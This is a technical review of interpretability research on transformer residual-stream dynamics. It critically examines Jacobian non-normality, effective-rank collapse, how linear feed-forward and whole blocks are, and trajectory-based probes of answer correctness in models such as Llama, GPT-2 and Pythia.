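In a pilot experiment, Golden took a matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of other prompts, and mixed the result into the state. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He sees this as validation that the matrix captures the model's semantic representations. But a matrix close to rank one sends almost every input in the same direction, so the experiment may amount to adding a fixed vector, a common way to steer a model. The natural comparison would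 be to add such a vector at the same strength.

### Non-normal layers

The ordinary Jacobian is the right tool for studying how a small disturbance spreads. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed it for every block of the open models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

They recorded each token's state in its full context but then ran the block on that token alone. With one token present, attention gives it a weight of 1 whatever its state, whereas in a real prompt the weight is spread over many tokens and shifts when the state changes. The calculation therefore exaggerates the token's attention to itself and omits both the other tokens and any change in the attention weights. The feed-forward part also receives a different input because attention's output is different. These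 Jacobians are exact for a block run on one token, but they may be poor approximations for the same block inside a prompt.

Their main finding concerns non-normality. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in size can still lengthen a vector for several steps, but only if it is non-normal, which rules out symmetric matrices and rotations. The earlier map (x, y) → (0.9x + 5y, 0.8y) does this because of the coefficient 5, which feeds y into x. The Henrici departure measures how much of a matrix's strength lies in such terms, and is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.97 for this map. In Llama it fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones.

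Another measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions they map to. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and about 0.016 by chance in Llama and OLMo.

| Self-alignment | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
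| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early Llama layers as near-pure rotators and the late ones as nearly symmetric. Calling the early layers rotators is misleading, because a rotation preserves every length and these layers stretch some directions about a million times as much as others.

The late symmetry comes largely from the residual connection. When they removed the identity from J and analysed the remainder, R, its self-alignment stayed below about 0.2 at every layer of Llama. R is far from symmetric throughout, but its size relative to J falls from 0.96 to 0.52, so the identity makes up more and more of J. This suggests that the identity causes the rising symmetry, although they argue that R's low self-alignment rules that out. The residual connection similarly raises the R² score for predicting the next state, whatever the block does.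 It would also explain why the untrained OLMo's eigenvalues cluster around 1 beyond the first layer, if its random blocks barely change the state.

### Complex eigenvalues are the default

About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs in every model and at every layer. Since complex eigenvalues describe rotation, Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotating modes at every depth.

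Random matrices have just as many complex eigenvalues. According to *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016), Edelman, Kostlan and Shub proved that an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has on average about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096 that is 51, with a standard deviation of about 5, so nearly 99% are complex. Adding the identity shifts every eigenvalue by 1, which doesn't change the count. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same result for entries of ±1. A product of m Gaussian matrices has more real eigenvalues, about √(2nm/π), as *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (2017) shows. By that formula, 93% of the eigenvalues would still be complex for a product of 32 matrices of this size.

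The angle of an eigenvalue is more informative than whether it is complex, because a complex pair such as 1 ± 0.001i turns a vector by only 0.06 degrees per step. In the untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues cluster tightly around 1 after the first layer, and training spreads them over the complex plane. This spread is reasonable evidence that training adds rotation, at least for isolated tokens.

### Multiplying the layers together

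By the chain rule, a small change at layer l reaches the final state through the product of all the Jacobians in between, which for Llama is

P_l = J_31 ··· J_(l+1) J_l

Fernando and Guitchounts measure this product's effective rank as exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σσ² and σ_i are the singular values. The effective rank equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, 6.7 for all 32 of Llama's layers, and 5.9 for all 42 of Gemma's. They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive, and that this limits how many independent features can pass from the embedding to the output.

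Effective rank can't support that conclusion, because it weights directions by strength. If a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves 999 others unchanged, its effective rank is 2.5, even though none of the 1,000 directions shrinks. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) defines effective rank using the singular values without squaring them, which gives about 720 for the same matrix. The product also describes only small changes to one token's state, so it leaves out any feature that reaches the output through other tokens.

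The low effective rank means that the linearised network amplifies a few directions far more than the rest. Multiplying the layers' matrices does not by itself guarantee this, because a product can have a higher effective rank than its factors, even though its exact rank cannot exceed theirs. For example, in two dimensions, if one layer stretches only the horizontal axis by 10 and the next stretches only the vertical axis by 10, each has an effective rank of 1.06, but their product has an effective rank of 2.

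Training seems to create much of the imbalance. The full product had an effective rank of about 326 in the untrained OLMo and 42 at the end of training. This is a fall by a factor of about eight, though the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. The true factor is probably larger, because the calculation kept only the 512 strongest singular values of each product, which caps the untrained figure. The same cap probably lowers the 436 for Llama.

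To find the cause, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition. It writes each layer's matrix, in a suitable set of perpendicular axes, as a triangle with the eigenvalues on the diagonal. The entries above the diagonal, like the 5 in the example, are the non-normal part. They multiplied this part by a constant in every layer and recomputed the product:

| Effective rank of the full product | Non-normal part removed | Unchanged | Doubled |
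|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The unchanged values for Llama and OLMo differ somewhat from the 6.7 and 42 above, which come from a separate calculation. The same treatment had little effect on the untrained OLMo. The size of the non-normal part alone doesn't explain the effect either, since replacing that part with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo.

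They conclude that the collapse comes from the non-normal part rather than the eigenvalues. This is convincing for OLMo, because removing that part brings the effective rank almost back to its untrained level. In Llama and Gemma, the rank even then stays at 45 and 39, so the eigenvalues, together with the axes, still cause a large part of the collapse.

The split between the two parts is also somewhat arbitrary, because the eigenvalues can go on the diagonal in any order. For the example map, one order leaves a matrix that multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.8, and the other almost exactly swaps those factors. Repeating the experiment with different orders would show whether the order matters over 32 layers.

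The experiment used each layer's Jacobian averaged over the 1,000 samples, and a product of averages may not describe any token. Suppose one layer multiplies a direction by 2 for half of the tokens and by 0 for the others, and the next layer does the reverse. Each average is 1, and so is their product, but every token's own product is 0. It would help to compare individual Jacobians with their mean in real prompts, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) does with 768 of them for each of four models. The experiment also changed only the linear product, so it can't show whether the model needs its non-normal part to predict text.

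### Do different blocks act on the same directions?

A single linear rule for the whole depth would be more plausible if the layers' Jacobians had the same strong directions. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the directions each layer writes into most strongly with those the next layer responds to most strongly. In Llama the overlap was at chance level, apart from a small rise at the last layer. After removing the identity, they found more overlap in the trained OLMo, but it was still low, at 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

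*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, by Aubry, Meng and colleagues, reports strong alignment, but it tests whether two blocks respond to the same input directions and write to the same output directions. The two results are compatible. Suppose two consecutive blocks each add a tenth of the first coordinate to the second. Their Jacobians are identical, so they match perfectly on this test. But the first block writes only to the second coordinate and the next block reads only the first, so the output-to-input overlap is zero.

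Their method uses R, the Jacobian without the identity, and computes it inside prompts of several tokens. If U′ and V′ hold the K strongest output and input directions of another block, they form

A = U′ᵀ R V′

When both blocks share their directions, A is diagonal and contains R's own largest singular values, s_1 to s_K. With S as the diagonal matrix of those values, the coupling score is

coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / Σ s_i

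where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In trained models, the matrices A had a clear diagonal, while in untrained ones different layers showed no such pattern. Coupling grew throughout the training of Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and it became strongest between neighbouring layers.

Aubry and colleagues also compared coupling with benchmark scores across more than 30 language models. A linear fit had an R² of 0.8, better than fits on parameter count, depth or width. The amount of training data could also explain this correlation. Pythia 12B saw 0.3 trillion tokens and scored 39, while Llama 3 8B saw 15 trillion and scored 62. If longer training raises both coupling and scores, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. The same applies to their three small vision transformers, where coupling predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.93 across training checkpoints. Several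 of the language models are also fine-tuned versions of others in the comparison, so they aren't independent data points.

A flaw in the score could contribute to the correlation. If two blocks have nothing in common, A is close to zero and the score is about 1 − ‖S‖/Σs_i, which is 1 − 1/√K when all K singular values are equal. The benchmark comparison set K to a tenth of the model's width, or about 410 for a width of 4,096, so unrelated blocks could score 0.95. Unrelated blocks score near 0 if one singular value dominates, so a model can get a higher score just by having more even singular values. Comparing each score with the one for randomly rotated directions would separate this effect from alignment. The diagonal patterns in A are better evidence of alignment, though they don't connect it to performance.

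Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling also explains why token paths grow exponentially and become straighter. If every block had the Jacobian R = USUᵀ, with the same U and S, a state along a shared direction with singular value s would grow by a factor of 1 + s at every layer. With s = 0.1, it would grow 17-fold over 30 layers. Such growth requires each block's input and output directions to match each other as well as those of the other blocks. The blocks that add a tenth of the first coordinate to the second are just as well coupled, but over 30 layers they turn (1, 0) into (1, 3), which is only about 3.2 times as long.

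The low self-alignment of R in Llama suggests that its blocks are closer to the second case, although that measurement used isolated tokens. The derivation also computes each update as the ordinary Jacobian times the state, the step that fails in Golden's reconstruction test. For a single token, doubling the state doesn't change attention's output, so attention's Jacobian times the state is zero however much attention adds to the stream.

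## What the linear part leaves unexplained

Even the best linear map for a block fails to predict part of each token's update. In the median layer of Oskin's 12-layer models, this remainder made up at least 38% to 45% of the update's squared length. Some of it comes from other tokens, whose information arrives through attention and which a model of one token's state doesn't include. The block's gates and activation functions also contribute, because they process the token's own state nonlinearly. Estimation error adds more, because a map fitted to limited data differs from the best one. A few tokens may have very large nonlinear responses that don't show up in an average. An operator shared by all layers, as in DMD, can't represent differences between layers, which may be one reason it does worst at both ends of the network.

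### Separating context from nonlinearity

Suppose h is a token's state before a block and u is its update. Let L(h) be the best linear prediction of u, including a constant, and let m(h) be the average of u over all the contexts in which the state h occurs. Then

u = L(h) + (m(h) − L(h)) + (u − m(h))

The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of u. The middle term is the nonlinear effect of the token's own state, and the last term comes from other tokens. For example, let h be −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and let the update be 3h + 3h² + w, where w is 1 or −1 depending on the other tokens. The three terms have variances of 6, 2 and 1. A linear model of h reaches an R² of 0.67 for the update, and a nonlinear model of h could reach 0.89. Explaining the remaining variance requires information about the other tokens.

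We can't make this split exactly for real states. After a few blocks, a state contains so much information about its context that it almost never occurs twice, so we can't compute m(h). A flexible enough function of h could predict what attention will add by identifying the text from h. The share of the remainder we attribute to missing context therefore depends on how flexible a function we allow.

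The feed-forward part avoids this problem because it takes only one token's vector as input. If we fit a linear map from its input to its output, no context is missing, so anything the map doesn't explain is nonlinearity or estimation error. For attention, the corresponding experiment is to give the linear model attention's output as an extra input, as Dhor and Chen did.

*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (Zhao, Pascual and colleagues, 2021) is an early study that treated the attention and feed-forward parts separately. BERT is a transformer that reads a whole text at once instead of from left to right. For each part, the study trained a linear map to maximise the cosine between predicted and true outputs. A high cosine is easy to get in BERT because its vectors point in similar directions. To correct for this, the study subtracted the average cosine c between random pairs of outputs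 and divided by 1 − c, so a cosine of 0.9 with c = 0.6 becomes 0.75. Over the first three layers the feed-forward parts became less linear and the attention parts more so. Both then stayed level until about layer 10 and became more linear after that. The paper does not compare the two parts' scores directly, because attention's remainder comes mostly from other tokens.

In *Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing one layer of a trained translation model with a linear map, training that map with the rest of the model frozen, and measuring how much translation quality drops. They used this test to argue that their design, which replaces the residual addition with a gated recurrent unit, uses each layer's nonlinearity more efficiently.

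Zhao and colleagues also replaced BERT's feed-forward parts with linear maps, starting from the last layer and working backwards, and then fine-tuned the model. This worked about as well as removing the parts entirely, so they concluded that only the nonlinear contribution of these parts matters. But fine-tuning could have adjusted the remaining weights to supply the linear contribution, in which case the result shows only that the linear contribution is easy to replace.

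### How linear the feed-forward parts are

Stuart Whipp's *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* measures how close to linear every feed-forward part is in three small language models, each with 12 blocks and 768 coordinates. Whipp ran the models on about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted an affine map from each part's input to its output by least squares, and computed the map's R² on a held-out fifth of the tokens. The R² is centred and covers the feed-forward output alone, so the residual connection can't raise it.

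| Block, counting from 0 | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | llama-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

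The scores jump between neighbouring blocks and follow no common trend. Some of the highest are misleading. In GPT-2's block 2, the full map has an R² of 0.996, but a rank-one map reaches 90% of that and the median coordinate's R² is only 0.16, so a single direction produces most of the score. Pythia's block 0 is more broadly linear, with a median coordinate R² of 0.89 and 376 directions needed to reach 90% of the full score.

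GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, so Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than architectural. The comparison rules out the activation function as the explanation, but the architectures differ in other ways. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward part run in parallel on the same input, whereas in GPT-2 the feed-forward part's input includes what attention has just added to the stream. Training one architecture several times from different random weights would be a better test.

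To examine the remainder, Whipp froze each linear map and trained an additional rank-16 term that multiplies linear functions of the input together. This term raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median block and by 0.13 at most. The gain was unrelated to the size of the remainder, with a correlation of 0.004 across all 36 blocks.

This result rules out a few dominant products, but not a large number of small ones. Llama-160M's feed-forward parts multiply two factors in each of their 3,072 hidden units. If the remainder were spread evenly over 3,072 products, 16 of them would recover only about 0.5% of it. A small two-layer network did slightly better than the product term, raising R² from 0.40 to 0.48 in llama-160M's block 1 and from 0.74 to 0.77 in GPT-2's block 10, both measured on a larger sample. It had a sixth as many parameters as the original feed-forward part in llama-160M and a quarter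 as many in GPT-2. The original part computes its output exactly from the input, so whatever the small network misses is still a function of the input, but one that needs more hidden units.

### Rare large responses

An R² averages over tokens, so finding rare large responses requires a measurement on each token. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted ridge maps to feed-forward parts in six models. He replaced one part at a time and recorded the change in loss at every token. The overall increase in perplexity varied widely:

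| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (without its first layer) | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513% |

In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the median token's loss by only 0.003. For the worst-affected 5% of tokens, loss rose by at least 0.45, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by at least 36%. Those tokens add at least 0.05 × 0.45 ≈ 0.023 to the average loss. Replacing any one layer from 2 to 15 raised perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, which is an average rise in loss of 0.016 to 0.025. The worst 5% therefore account for roughly the whole average rise, and the increases and decreases in loss on the other tokens must nearly cancel.

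Balogh describes tokens whose loss changes little as near-linear, but a token's feed-forward output can change a lot without affecting its loss. This can happen, for instance, if later layers compensate for the change or if the model already gave the next word a very high probability.

He then trained a gate, a simple classifier that takes the feed-forward part's input and chooses between the linear map and the original. The gate scored 0.54 to 0.61 at picking out the tokens that needed the original, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. It still sent 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map in GPT-2 while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Much of that result has little to do with the gate, since sending a random 40% of tokens through the map should raise perplexity by roughly 40% as much as sending all of them, or 0.6% to 1% in layers 2 to 15. The gate did help in layer 9,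 where perplexity fell by 0.1% with 35% of tokens going through the linear map.

The need for nonlinearity seems to depend more on context than on the token. Thirteen features of the token, such as frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in that need. In the last layer, a gate given only what context had added to the token's vector scored 0.605, almost the same as the 0.609 for a gate given the whole vector. A gate given only the token's embedding scored 0.567.

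Balogh's other evidence on this point is less convincing. He listed 221 tokens whose average cost exceeded 0.05 and found almost no correlation between their original costs and their costs on other texts (0.04 and −0.06). But 5% of costs are 0.45 or more, so the standard deviation of a single cost is at least about 0.1. He required at least ten occurrences of each token, and an average over ten has a standard error of at least 0.03, so many tokens probably made the list by chance.

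### Estimation error

A poorly fitted linear map makes a layer look more nonlinear than it is. When Whipp fitted the map for GPT-2's block 1 by gradient descent, it reached an R² of 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution scores 0.95. The inputs vary much more along some directions than others, so gradient descent would have needed about 50,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues trained their BERT maps by gradient descent for three passes over 39,271 examples, or about 1,800 steps if each batch held 64. Their scores may be too low for the same reason.

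Exact least squares also needs enough data. With n tokens, d coordinates and roughly Gaussian inputs, the fitted map's error on held-out tokens is about n/(n − d) times that of the best linear map. For 12,000 fitted tokens and 768 coordinates, this factor is only 1.07. But Whipp also tested two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, which has 2,048 coordinates, and found an R² of 0.04 to 0.07. If that fit also used 12,000 tokens, the factor is 1.21, and a true R² of 0.21 would appear as 0.05.

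The median coordinate in TinyLlama had a negative R². The best linear map can't do worse than the mean on the kind of data it was fitted to, so a negative score must come from estimation error or a difference between the fitting and test text. Whipp's conclusion that linear replacement works very poorly in larger models needs more data. The same caution applies to Balogh's 513% for Pythia-2.8B, because he fitted 2,560 coordinates with only 10,000 tokens, which inflates the expected test error by a factor of about 1.34.

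The choice of text can matter more than the number of tokens. GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in Whipp's main survey and 0.74 with twice as many tokens. When he cut the data into five consecutive pieces and tested on each in turn, the block averaged 0.43. Doubling the tokens lowers the factor only from 1.07 to 1.03, so most of this spread must have another cause. The profile across blocks is steadier than the individual scores. The Wikipedia profile correlated at 0.95 or more with the profiles from *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles.

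The increase in perplexity from substituting a linear map can vary just as much between studies. For block 2 of Pythia-160M, Balogh reports an increase of 53 points and Whipp reports 56, but for block 0 they report about 8 and 52, respectively.

### Replacing whole blocks

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps to whole blocks, including attention. He subtracted the input from the output before fitting, so his R² describes only the update, without the skip connection. It is therefore not comparable with the linearity score of 0.99 for the full state. His R² is also uncentred, which can raise it.

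In Mistral 7B, which has 32 blocks, the linear maps had an R² of 0.168 for the first block, 0.452 for block 5, 0.580 for block 15, 0.638 for block 25 and 0.930 for the last. Salfati interprets this as nonlinear construction of features in early blocks, followed by nearly linear refinement. However, he fitted the maps on 8,192 tokens and apparently computed R² on the same ones. With 4,096 coordinates, an unpenalised fit would explain about half the variance in pure noise. His ridge penalty lowers that figure by an unknown amount, so the middle values are hard to interpret.

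The first block's input is the bare token embedding, which contains no information about the other tokens. This missing context may explain the block's low score, and could also explain why DMD fails at the first step.

Salfati reports scores of about 0.95 in every block of GPT-2. These scores vary far less across blocks than Whipp's results for the feed-forward parts alone, probably because of Salfati's method. He confines each prediction to the directions that hold 95% of the update's squared length, so a map that is perfect within those directions scores about 0.95. There may be only a few such directions if outliers dominate the update.

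The replacement test on held-out text is stronger evidence. Salfati replaced Mistral's last block, which has 218 million parameters, with a rank-773 linear map that has 6.3 million. Perplexity rose by 1.71 from a baseline of about 11.3. Deleting only the block's feed-forward part raised perplexity by 3.05. So the linear part is useful here, unlike in the BERT experiment with fine-tuning.

Replacing five blocks in sequence with fitted maps raised perplexity by 151. Salfati attributes this to two causes. Errors accumulate, as in a rollout, because the residual connection carries each map's error into every later state. The inputs also shift, because each map was fitted to states from the intact model, but after one replacement the next map receives different states.

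Shifted inputs do the most damage when the original block would have corrected the error. Suppose a block adds x(1 − x²/2) to a one-dimensional state x, and x is always 1 or −1 in the intact model. The update is then always x/2, so a linear map with slope 0.5 fits perfectly. If an earlier replacement changes a state of 1 to 1.2, the correct next state is still 1.5. The original block would give 1.536, removing most of the error. The linear map gives 1.8, increasing the error from 0.2 to 0.3, even though its R² on undisturbed states is 1.

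Salfati's data don't separate the two causes. As evidence of shifted inputs, he reports that R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the five replacements. He doesn't say which model he used. In Mistral, block 25 already scores 0.638 with every other block intact, so R² could have fallen to 0.60 simply because he had moved on to less linear blocks.

Balogh's results are clearer evidence that replacements interact. He replaced the feed-forward parts of layers 4 to 15 in GPT-2 Medium all at once. If each of the twelve replacements independently raised perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, together they would raise it by 21% to 34%, but the actual increase was 246%. Refitting each map on the states produced by the earlier replacements would show how much of the excess comes from shifted inputs.

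Further training can repair some of the damage. Balogh replaced four of these parts with frozen linear maps and trained the rest of the model on more Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell to 10.2% below the original model's, and to 13.5% below after longer training. An unmodified model given the same extra training improved by 14.8%, which weakens his conclusion that the original nonlinear parts were "actively harmful". A version with trainable gates that mix each linear map with the original part improved by 17.3%, with the nonlinear parts still making up about a third of the mixture.

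### Variance and importance

A remainder with little variance could still determine what the model predicts. Salfati tested this by projecting GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 onto its directions of greatest variance and discarding the rest.

| Directions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
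| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding the last 0.1% of the variance triples perplexity. A rank-limited DMD operator discards directions in this way at every step.

Outliers probably explain much of the result. Two directions account for 90% of the variance after block 3. If those directions reflect massive activations, the remaining variance may contain nearly all the differences between ordinary tokens. Repeating the test without the outlier tokens and coordinates would show whether variance is a poor guide in general or only when outliers dominate it.

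Salfati explains a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it. He added a little noise along each direction, found that the sensitivity was about the same for all of them, and concluded that importance is spread broadly over the directions. But by his formula, equal sensitivity makes importance proportional to variance, so importance should be concentrated in the same few directions as the variance. Small noise may be a bad stand-in for deleting a direction.

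He also compared the 128 directions of greatest variance in Mistral's block 15 with the 128 that best predict the last block's output. They overlapped by 4%, compared with about 3% for random directions. But if he used his 8,192 calibration tokens, the method for finding predictive directions could find nearly perfect correlations in noise, since each of the two blocks has 4,096 coordinates. Directions chosen from noise would also overlap by about 3%. He applied a penalty against this, which may have reduced the problem.

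Whipp's block replacements are stronger evidence for the same point. In llama-160M, the linear map for block 0 has an R² of 0.96, yet replacing the block with it raises perplexity by 76 from a base of about 41. Adding the product term raises R² by only 0.002 but reduces the perplexity increase from 76 to 43.

### Updates as a signal of correct reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Other work studies whether updates are linked to correct answers. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a question with a candidate answer and recorded the update, which they call displacement, at every layer and token. They then trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network, to predict from these updates whether the answer was correct.

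With Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, averaged 79.3% on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe on a middle layer's state. Simple summaries of the path, such as the length of each update or the angle between successive updates, worked on some benchmarks and failed on others.

The advantage over the probe may not come from using updates. Damirchi and colleagues trained the same LSTM on the raw states, and it reached 83.6% after training on ARC-Challenge, better than with updates. Raw states and updates did equally well after training on ARC-Easy, and updates did better only after training on OpenBookQA, by 76.8% to 69.9%. One of their scores also looks suspicious, because the LSTM got 96.9% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. An accidental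 feature of how they built the candidate answers might explain that.

A follow-up, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026), counts a question as solved only if the correct answer outscores every wrong one. On ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on one state solved 68.6% of questions and the LSTM on updates solved 62.2%. Averaged over eight benchmarks and three training sets, the LSTM scored 2.7 points higher than the probe in Llama 3.1 8B, the same in Qwen2.5-14B and 2.5 points lower in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

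According to the paper, the same update can mean different things at different places in the state space. Its detector therefore combines the updates with two reduced descriptions of location. One is which of 128 learned regions the answer's last token falls in, and the other is the directions, without the lengths, of the answer's states at six layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding these raised accuracy on unseen benchmarks by 7 to 12 points over updates alone. An update-only LSTM five times the size of the whole detector was still about ten points less accurate, so the gain doesn't come from extra parameters.

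A variant of the detector gives each input its own score, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Benchmark | Updates | State directions | Updates, directions and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| Story Cloze (endings of short stories) | 81.6% | 94.8% | 96.1% |
| FACTOR-expert (texts with one altered fact) | 40.3% | 69.5% | 57.2% |
| VitaminC (claims checked against evidence) | 60.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |

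Location provides most of the signal on the first three benchmarks, and on FACTOR-expert the combination is worse than the state directions alone. Updates are the better signal only on VitaminC. These figures come from a single training run.

Neither paper tests the remainder separately, because the displacement is the whole update, including its linear part. A linear prediction computed from a token's state adds no information to that state, so anything new in the update must be in the remainder. One could compare a classifier trained on a single layer's states with one trained on those states plus the remainder. Part of the remainder is a nonlinear function of the state, so a classifier with unlimited capacity wouldn't need that part, but a small one might.

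### The linear map as a baseline

The linear model is most useful for showing which layers and tokens need a more complicated explanation. Least squares has an exact solution, so the fit doesn't depend on training settings, and it leaves an error vector for every token that we can examine. In GPT-2's block 1, the linear map reaches an R² of 0.95, and replacing the feed-forward part with it raises perplexity by only 1.1, from about 64. Most of the block's coordinates are individually far from linear, with a median R² of 0.26, but this hardly affects the predictions, so a detailed account of the block's nonlinear units would explain very little of the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

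The size of the remainder can direct us to the wrong layers, which is the strongest argument against using it to find important nonlinear processing. In llama-160M, block 3 has the most linear feed-forward part, with an R² of 0.98, yet replacing that part with its linear map adds 40 points of perplexity. Block 10 has an R² of 0.56, and the same replacement adds only 9. Someone who started where the linear fit is worst would reach block 3 last, well after block 10. Measuring the change in loss when the map replaces the original part, as Balogh did for each token, avoids this mistake. But we learn little from this measurement about the effect of several replacements at once, or about how a layer responds to states that the intact model never produces.
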